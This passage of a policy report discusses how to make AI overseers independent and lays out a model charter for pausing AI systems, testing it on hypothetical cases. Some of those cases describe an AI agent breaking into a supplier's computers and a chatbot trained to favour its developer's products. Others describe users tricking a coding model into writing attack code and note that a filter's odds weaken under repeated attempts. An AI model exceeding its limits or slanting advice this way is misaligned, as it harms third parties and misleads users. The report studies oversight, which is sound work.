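Independence here means that nobody with a stake in a decision can reward or punish the people who make it. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI next year is therefore not independent of OpenAI, even if nobody can fire them. Protecting an overseer from political pressure also tends to expose it to company pressure, and vice versa. An overseer that depends on a yearly grant from the legislature has to please politicians, and replacing the grant with company fees means it has to please companies instead.

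### Appointment, tenure, money and staff

A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates to head the Government Accountability Office, the president nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nominee. The head can serve only one 15-year term, and so has no reason to please the president or Congress in the hope of being reappointed.

Staggered terms can give a board similar protection. If nine members each serve a single nine-year term and one leaves every year, a president who serves four years picks four of the nine. With five members and five-year terms, a president picks a majority within about three years.

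Long terms don't help much if a government can dismiss people early, so laws often allow dismissal only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty. A government can sometimes get round such a law by abolishing the office. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the end of 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end. The EU's highest court ruled that this broke EU law, but not until April 2014, when only a few months of his original term remained.

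Guaranteed funding has a similar weakness, because an agency's leader can decline it. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't cut off its funding through the yearly budget. In February 2025, after President Trump had replaced the bureau's director, the acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter.

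In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests funding an AI regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten the regulator's income. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead fund a new authority from the fees AI companies pay for a charter to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Depending on how she sets the fees, her authority could lose money whenever it refused a charter, which would give it an undesirable incentive to approve applications.

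An overseer also needs its own experts, or it has to take the company's word for what a test result means. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million. He would also borrow company staff for the committees that draft rules. They would bring current knowledge, but knowing they would return to their old employer could make them less independent.

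Many governments make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they have overseen, for fear that inspectors will go easy on a future employer. The evidence for this is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show how good they were. There were some signs that those based in Washington had instead been more lenient.

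AI evaluators have fewer potential employers than lawyers do, and most of the highest-paying ones are companies they evaluate. A long waiting period would therefore deter many good applicants unless the overseer paid them while they waited. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers and conflict rules, so that people don't treat it as a step toward a job at an AI company.

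### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The US Congress can no longer protect most federal regulators from dismissal. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, and Slaughter sued.

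In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter on 29 June 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld protection for FTC commissioners against dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can't do all the work alone. Other officials therefore use that power on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to dismiss them at will in order to answer for what they do. The Court considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies all executive.

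The power to halt a company's main product is serious, and Roberts is right that voters should know whom to blame for misusing it. He also argued that agencies shielded from the president often end up serving Congress instead. But voters judge a president on many things at once, and few will change their vote over one AI model. The president also has a personal stake in how chatbots answer questions about the president.

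Strictly, the Court decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of agencies have similar protections, which are now on "precarious legal footing". The law firm Jones Day (2026) reads the ruling as covering the heads of executive agencies generally, but leaving lower officials and civil servants for later cases. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, warns in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) that policy may now swing more from one president to the next.

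On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the long history of independent control over money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this was "in serious tension" with the FTC ruling, according to Talking Points Memo. An AI regulator created in 2027 would have no such history to cite.

The ruling may still allow Congress to protect an AI overseer that only inspects and reports. The Supreme Court recalled an earlier case that distinguished enforcing the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and it declined to say exactly where executive power ends. If Congress did so, an agency under the president would hold the power to pause. The president could ignore the inspectors' findings, but would have trouble keeping them from the public.

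Congress can also make it harder for an agency to act by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Such rules help protect companies from a hostile government, but they do much less to protect the public when the government favors a company. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to order a pause. A president who wanted to punish a company would need at least one vote from outside the governing party. But a president who wanted to protect a company could dismiss two members, and the remaining three would be too few to order a pause.

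*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and that one group of business leaders wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If Congress gives that power to an ordinary agency, presidents of either party will control it. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the power back, since a president is likely to veto the bill. The ruling concerns only the federal government, so California could still give its own AI commission fixed terms and protection from the governor, if the state constitution allowed it.

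### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

A private body might escape the ruling altogether. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must belong to it, and the SEC supervises it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI in July 2026. A few days later Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. No public decision seems to have followed.

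Thomas works out the idea in the most detail. All American frontier developers would have to belong to the oversight body, and together they would elect some of its board. Independent members would outnumber these industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent ones, so neither group could fill the board with its allies. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas argues that the president couldn't dismiss board members because the board would be private.

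The president would still control the supervising agency. Courts don't let a private body make binding rules on its own, so the agency would have to approve every rule, and some judges have suggested that it must also be able to edit them. The agency could veto new board members too. Thomas would limit its edits to listed subjects and require it to give reasons. A government supervisor can also take back a private regulator's work. On 20 November the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of American stock and options trading that FINRA and the exchanges run jointly, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC may well run the system better.

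It's also unclear whether a private body could halt anything by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private regulator probably can't put a company out of business unless the government is involved. In October 2026 a fined broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house penalties (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). Under Thomas's plan, models would have to pass the private body's tests before release, but he expects the government supervisor to handle suspensions of models already in use. The private body, though it is the most independent part of the system, would therefore have little say over a model that turned out to be dangerous after release.

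The other danger is industry influence. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues mention a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public interest. On 2 November, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

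The public majority goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that traders had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. FINRA argues that the conflict ended when the organisation sold Nasdaq, and it would keep a public majority on its audit committee. That may answer the problem of 1996, but brokers still have an interest in lenient rules. An AI law should set the balance of seats itself, so that the regulator and its supervisor can't change it on their own.

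A private board would probably be harder for a president to capture than an ordinary agency, but easier for companies to capture. Which risk matters more depends on whether one is more worried about another order like the Fable 5 order or another case like Hugging Face.

### Who guards the guardians

Every safeguard so far relies on a supervisor, a court, a legislature or somebody else who may also be dishonest or careless. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2008), based on his Nobel lecture. The question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked it about the men a husband hires to watch his wife.

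Hurwicz studied how to design rules that give people reasons to behave as the designer wants. He pointed out that someone has to enforce the rules, because people can break them. A factory can bribe its inspector. A second inspector can watch the first, but the factory can bribe that one too, and so on without end.

His answer was that the chain can stop if some of the people in it care about honest enforcement for its own sake. Suppose the third inspector is honest and can see and punish what the second one does. Then even a selfish second inspector has a reason to punish the first for taking bribes, and the first has a reason to refuse them. So an overseer can work with some selfish people in it, as long as an honest person can see what is going on and act on it. No rule can guarantee that it will have such a person.

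In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked how a government should organise regulators who might hide what they know in return for a share of the company's profits. A single regulator who knows everything has a lot to sell, because its silence is worth a lot to the company. Two regulators who each know only part, and can't be sure what the other has found, each have less to sell, so the government can keep them honest more cheaply.

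A simplified example shows why. Suppose an AI company gains $100 million by hiding a fault that any overseer would act on. A single overseer that finds the fault could sell its silence for up to $100 million. If two other overseers also look for the fault, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing it, then bribing the first leaves the company only a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of keeping the fault hidden, so the first one's silence is worth at most $4 million. The company might try to bribe all three, but then each could hold out for a very large bribe, and any of them could expose the others.

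### Three overseers and one decision

Several overseers are also less likely than one to miss a danger by honest mistake, but they may stop more safe systems. Suppose each of three overseers misses a danger 20% of the time, wrongly wants to stop a safe system 5% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

If three bodies each miss 20% of dangers and wrongly stop 5% of safe systems, and their errors are independent, the results depend on how many must agree to a pause. When any one of them can order it, a danger gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, but at least one wrongly stops a safe system 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time. When two must agree, a danger gets through if at least two miss it, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. The same formula, with 5% in place of 20%, shows that they wrongly stop a safe system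 0.7% of the time.

| Who can order a pause | Real dangers missed | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three together | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Only all three together | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring two overseers to agree misses fewer dangers and stops fewer safe systems than relying on a single overseer. Choosing between that rule and letting any one of them act depends on how common dangers are and how bad each mistake is. If one release in 20 is dangerous, letting any one overseer act is better only if missing a danger is at least 27 times as bad as stopping a safe system. It surely is for an AI system that might help someone make a nerve agent, but not for a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

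The two rules also work well together. Any one overseer could order a pause of a few days, and a second would have to agree to anything longer, so most mistaken pauses would be short. In 9.6% of real dangers, exactly one of the three overseers objects, and that overseer would have a few days to convince another.

These figures depend heavily on the overseers' mistakes being independent. Suppose that in half of all cases the overseers rely on the same test, so they are all right or all wrong together. If any one of them can order a pause, they now miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of dangers, 13 times as many as before. If they always rely on the same test, the figures are 20% and 5%, the same as for a single overseer, although the public pays for three.

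A shared funder can do as much damage with much less interference. If it gets all three overseers to keep quiet about one real danger in ten, they fail to report 10% + 0.9 × 0.8% ≈ 10.7% of dangers. Their other work would look excellent, so outsiders would have little reason to suspect it.

Overseers can also become less careful when they know that others are checking. If each missed 58% of dangers, the three together would be about as likely to miss one as a single careful overseer. To keep their mistakes as independent as possible, they should have different funders and write their own tests, and none should see the others' results before reporting its own. This costs more and gives more people access to a company's secrets.

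### Answerable without taking orders

An independent overseer may still be wrong, lazy or biased. People outside it can make it explain itself, and can correct some of its mistakes, without telling it what to decide about a particular AI system.

An overseer should first publish the reasons for its decisions. When some of the evidence has to stay secret, it could follow a rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for company decisions, under which a government may classify what a record contains but never the fact that the record exists.

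The overseer should also record its decisions not to act. Such a record would have helped GAO work out why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped the Davis-Besse order. Reading every file would take too long, but an outside reviewer could draw 30 at random. If the overseer had handled one in ten badly, the reviewer would have a 96% chance of drawing at least one of those.

An overseer blamed only for disasters will pause systems too often, and one blamed only for unnecessary pauses will pause them too rarely. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether the evidence was disclosed, the uncertainty stated and warnings answered in writing. They compare judging by results to judging surgeons by their death rates, which a surgeon can keep low by refusing very sick patients.

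A company will appeal a pause, but people harmed by a failure to pause often have no way to complain. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

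Britain partly addresses this by letting approved consumer groups send the competition regulator a "super-complaint", to which it must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. An AI law could give a similar right to companies in Hugging Face's position, with a much shorter deadline. The overseer could still refuse to act, but it would have to explain why.

An outside reviewer doesn't need power over the overseer, which helps with Hurwicz's regress. For example, teams of auditors from other countries periodically review GAO. They can't order GAO to change a finding, but they have little to gain from flattering it and can recognize good work. An AI overseer could ask its British or Japanese counterpart to examine its methods every few years. The reviewers would need access to company secrets, so they might not get to see everything they want.

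Finally, an overseer's mandate can expire unless the legislature renews it, a milder version of Rousseau's plan to suspend the tribunate. In 1978 Congress provided for independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and whom the government could not easily dismiss. Congress had to renew the law every five years. In 1994 one of these prosecutors, Kenneth Starr, took over an inquiry into President Clinton's involvement in a property deal, and by 1998 he was investigating Clinton's affair with an intern. Both parties had become unhappy with such open-ended investigations. By letting the law lapse in 1999, Congress ended a power that had grown too broad, without ever telling a prosecutor whom to charge.

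But the same law had also lapsed in December 1992, and Congress took 18 months to bring it back. To avoid a gap like that in AI oversight, the legislature should have to vote on renewal at least a year before the mandate ends, and any pause in force on the last day should continue until a court has reviewed it.

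## A model charter tested on hard cases

*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, apparently the first time it had done this to a commercial AI product. Anthropic replied that governments should be able to block unsafe AI releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

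The charter below sets out one such process. It was written for this report, and no government or company has proposed or adopted it. The overseer can inspect and pause AI systems but not rewrite them, and a separate panel of judges and technical experts decides whether a pause may continue.

1. The overseer may inspect any AI model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, and may see the developer's records and question its staff. This includes models that the developer never releases. *(Guards against taking the company's word.)*
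2. The overseer may not change a system's outputs, instructions, filters or training, or tell a developer what change to make. *(Guards against steering users.)*
3. The overseer may order a pause if a system gives people a dangerous capability they couldn't get from systems already available, if a system has acted outside its developer's limits in a way that could cause serious harm, or if the developer has withheld or falsified records. For a serious danger that nobody foresaw, it may order one 72-hour pause, which only a court may extend. The opinions in a system's answers are never a ground. *(Guards against pausing whatever the overseer dislikes.)*
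4. A pause covers a whole training run, release or kind of use, never particular answers or named customers. It must stop no more than the danger requires, and must spare any use where stopping would do more harm than continuing. *(Guards against editing by deletion, and against needless harm.)*
5. A pause lasts up to 72 hours. The panel may extend it by up to 30 days at a time and to 90 days in all, and must ask for better evidence each time. Only a court may stop a system for longer. *(Guards against endless bargaining.)*
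6. With each order, the overseer publishes its ground, its evidence and a test that would end the pause. It shows any secret evidence to the panel. It may not change the test during the pause. *(Guards against shifting demands.)*
7. When a developer submits a repair, the overseer has ten days to lift the pause or show which part of the test the system failed. If it does neither, outside testers chosen by the panel run the test, and their result decides. *(Guards against unexplained refusals.)*
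8. The developer may appeal to a court, but the pause stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Anyone harmed by a system may ask the overseer to act, and must get a written answer within ten days. *(Guards against stopping too much or too little.)*
9. The overseer and the developers publish, within a week, every request from a public official to change, stop or restart a system. *(Guards against pressure without an order.)*
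10. Members of the overseer and the panel serve single fixed terms, and only a court may remove them, for misconduct. They may not work for a developer for two years afterwards. A levy set by law pays for both bodies. *(Guards against capture.)*

Much of this comes from the clinical holds that the FDA places on drug trials. The FDA has more discretion than its list of grounds suggests. According to its *IND Application Procedures*, the agency's head can stop some less rigorous trials simply by finding that they aren't in the public interest. The charter's exception for unforeseen dangers is similar, but expires after three days unless a court agrees. To end a trial programme permanently, the FDA must follow a separate procedure under the federal regulations published by eCFR, giving written notice and allowing 30 days for a correction or explanation. The charter also treats permanent bans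 separately, leaving them to the courts.

The $100 million threshold comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two US representatives introduced in July 2026. It would let the secretary of Homeland Security order companies to limit or shut down dangerous systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would cover only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The charter drops both requirements so that it also covers unreleased models, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

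The last clause would not work for a US federal agency, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president dismiss its heads at will. A state or another country could still adopt it.

### A dangerous capability the day before release

On Monday, a day before a company plans to release a new model, the overseer's testers find that the model can write working attacks on hospital networks. No model on the market can do this, so the overseer orders a 72-hour pause that evening. It also publishes a test, which the model passes if ten skilled testers can't get a working attack out of it in a week.

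On Thursday the panel hears both sides. If the company shows that the attack works only on software that hospitals stopped using years ago, it releases the model on Friday, three days late. Otherwise the panel extends the pause for up to 30 days, and the company chooses how to fix the problem.

The company might also ask to offer the model to a few security firms first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 this way, with officials approving access customer by customer. Under the charter, the overseer could exempt defensive security work from the pause, but the company would pick the customers.

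This result is acceptable because preventing attacks on hospitals is worth a three-day delay, even if many such alarms turn out to be false. A careful company might have delayed the release without an order. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026 and put off early training of its next model by six weeks. But its chief executive said that no particular danger had prompted the training delay, so we can't infer much about what a company would do the night before a launch.

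Anthropic would probably change the clause on time limits so that a judge, rather than the overseer, orders even the first pause. In October it told California's governor that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). Courts can act overnight, but a judge ruling that quickly would mostly have to trust whichever side explained the tests better.

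Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that officials should have such powers. He warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet without trying to do better. The charter has some of this problem, because a company that knows the grounds for a pause may test only for those, though inspectors could still publish any other faults they found.

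### A minister wants a political answer changed

A month before an election, a popular chatbot tells people who ask that rents rose after the government's housing reform. The housing minister phones the head of the overseer and asks that the chatbot give a more balanced answer. The overseer has to refuse, because it may not tell the company what to change or pause a system for its opinions. It publishes the minister's request within a week.

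The minister might next look for a lawful excuse to pause the chatbot. A compliant overseer could demand ten years of training records by Friday and then impose a pause because the company had withheld some. The panel would probably refuse to extend the pause. But if the overseer waited until the last three days of the campaign, the chatbot would be offline on election day whatever the panel thought. The clause on time limits should therefore require the panel's prior consent for any pause in the week before an election, unless lives are at risk.

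After the Fable 5 order, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warned that the administration could use a pause to make models represent "a certain version of the world". When Fable 5 returned, the commerce secretary wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure its "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He probably meant security, but the charter would have required him to name the test that Fable 5 had failed.

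The charter doesn't remove a minister's other powers. Bove notes that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A minister could similarly cancel a contract with the chatbot's developer, and the developer might then soften the answer about rents without anyone asking.

The charter therefore gives an acceptable result only with regard to the overseer. It also has a drawback. If the minister is right that rents fell, the overseer can publish the correct figures but can't correct the chatbot.

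### A developer suspected of favouring itself

A small software company complains that a leading chatbot keeps recommending its own developer's office software. The overseer sends inspectors, who describe two products to the chatbot, ask which one suits a small business, then swap the names and ask again. Over 2,000 questions, the chatbot chooses the product with its developer's name 64% of the time. If it had no preference, that figure would nearly always fall between 47% and 53%.

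The test doesn't show that anyone did this on purpose, because the model may have learned it from a lot of advertising. So the inspectors ask for the rules the developer used to score answers during training, and find one that rewards mentions of the developer's own products.

The overseer can do little about this, because recommending office software is not a dangerous capability and the chatbot is doing what its developer trained it to do. If the developer hands over its records, the overseer can only publish the finding and inform the consumer and competition authorities. If the developer hides them, the overseer can pause the chatbot for 72 hours, and the panel can extend the pause until the records arrive, up to the 90-day limit.

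Publicity may be enough to make a developer correct a problem. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 came out with a policy that covertly limited its use for AI research, and that Anthropic withdrew the policy a day later after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". An office-software company has fewer well-connected supporters than AI researchers do, so a less obvious bias against it could last much longer.

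The result is tolerable but slow, and users may get skewed advice for months while another agency investigates. A critic would also let the overseer pause a system whose developer has hidden from users something that shapes its answers. The FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed ideology shows the danger, because an overseer that disliked a chatbot's politics could pause it just by finding an undisclosed instruction. Limiting the new power to hidden commercial interests would reduce that risk.

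### Hospitals depend on the model

Four hundred hospitals use an AI model to check prescriptions. Other companies use the same model to run office agents, and one of these agents breaks into a supplier's computers. The overseer orders a 72-hour pause on the model's use in agents and its sale to new customers, on the ground that the model has acted outside its developer's limits. The hospitals keep their access. The panel extends the pause while the developer works on the agents.

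Suppose that 10,000 of the hospitals' prescriptions each month contain a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the model misses 1% of these while staff working alone would miss 3%. Without the exemption, pausing the whole model for a month would let through about 200 more dangerous prescriptions. The FDA has the opposite default. When it suspends a running trial, patients already in it normally have to stop taking the drug, unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety.

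A partial pause works only if the developer can tell which customers are hospitals. Anthropic could not separate Fable 5's users by nationality, so everyone lost access. A hospital with its own contract is easy to identify, but the developer may have no record of a hospital that uses the model through prescription software bought from a supplier.

The decision is harder when the danger is inside the hospitals. If attackers can also use the prescription checker to read patients' records, leaving it on exposes the records, but switching it off lets dangerous prescriptions through. An overseer that could rewrite the system might disconnect the checker from the records and keep the rest running. Under the charter, only the developer can do this. While the overseer waits, it has to decide which harm is worse, though it can barely estimate either.

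Anthropic opposes kill switches for whole models and would change the clause on scope. CNA reports that the company prefers to disable a particular agent or cut off a specific customer, and a developer can do either without an order. If the overseer could cut off named customers, it could also decide which newspapers may use a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a better change, which could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. An overseer that chose the backup would be rewriting the system, so the charter could instead require developers to choose and test their own before they sell to hospitals. Small organisations would benefit most. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security says that large companies can afford a wider range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same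 few.

### The weights are already public

A developer publishes a model's weights. Six weeks later, the overseer's testers find that anyone who retrains the model for a day can get useful help with making a nerve agent. The overseer orders the developer to stop offering the download and to suspend its own online version for 72 hours.

The order can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that you would have to find every copy of an AI system before you could shut it down. People who want a nerve agent are among those most likely to have kept a copy of this model. The panel might extend the pause once to prevent some new downloads, but should let it lapse when other websites offer the same file. Otherwise the pause would hurt the developer's ordinary customers without making anyone safer.

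The overseer can still warn people. It should start with the police and the companies that sell the ingredients, because a public warning would also tell attackers which model to look for.

The charter doesn't give an acceptable result here, and no rewording would recall the copies. A critic would change the inspection clause to require developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing weights, so that the overseer could test the model while a pause would still work. The notice period would slow the release of open models, which researchers and small companies rely on, and foreign developers could ignore it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, came close to the best American models in July. Its release prompted dozens of companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, to ask the US government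 in a letter to leave open models unrestricted.

Public weights also make it harder to pause other models. The charter treats a dangerous capability as a ground for a pause only if people couldn't get it from systems already available. Once a public model can help with a nerve agent, the overseer can't pause a later one merely for offering the same help. This makes sense because pausing the later model would barely reduce the danger, but it lets the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone.

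Pauses may make this situation more common. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the events of June sped up efforts by businesses and governments to get AI that nobody else can switch off.

### Three repairs and no explanation

The overseer has paused a coding model because users can trick it into writing code for attacks. The developer submits three repairs, one after another, and the overseer replies each time that the repair is "not sufficient".

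The charter should prevent this after the first reply. The overseer had to publish a test with its original order, and it now has ten days to show which part of that test the repaired model failed. If the overseer doesn't, the panel's outside testers run the test, and the model returns to service if it passes.

The test should state how many attempts the testers get and what counts as a successful attempt. While Fable 5 was offline, the newsletter *AI #173* complained that officials wanted Anthropic to "fix" a flaw that nobody could fix, because a model that can repair insecure code also reveals where the code is weak. Whether Anthropic's new filter, which has a success rate of over 99%, counts as a fix depends on the test. If a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through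 at least once. The definition of a successful attempt matters too, since Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Without such a clause, a developer might get little help from the courts. In 2021 the FDA refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. An appeals court ruled against the agency, accusing it of a "surprise switcheroo" for using criteria that did not match its earlier guidance, according to the National Law Review's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (No. 23-1038)* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in April 2025.

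The charter also has to let the overseer explain a refusal without dictating the remedy. FDA practice offers two models. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a letter suspending a drug trial must list the steps the company has to take. This comes close to dictating, although the company can also convince the agency in some other way that the trial is safe. When the FDA rejects a finished drug, it recommends, where possible, actions the company *might* take, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). Under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the company can then meet officials to discuss the next steps and, in a scientific dispute, suggest that they consult outside experts.

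The charter is stricter than either, because it forbids the overseer to tell a developer what change to make. An inspector who knows that one extra line of code would solve the problem can't say so, even while the developer loses money. If the clause on rewriting allowed non-binding suggestions, as a critic would prefer, a developer that is losing money would treat them as orders because they came from the body that can end the pause. Researchers treat suggestions from their ethics boards in much the same way. Outside testers could make suggestions more safely, as long as different people tested the result.

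A full explanation can also spoil the test. If the overseer hands over all 40 prompts that broke the model, the developer can block those 40 without fixing the underlying fault. The overseer should probably show half of them and keep the rest for the next test.

With these changes the result is acceptable, as long as a repair exists and the developer can find it in time. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retraining it to allow more harmless uses. If each repair takes three weeks and each answer ten days, three rounds take 93 days, but the charter allows a pause of only 90. A court would then have to decide whether to keep the model offline, possibly over a fault that nobody knows how to repair.
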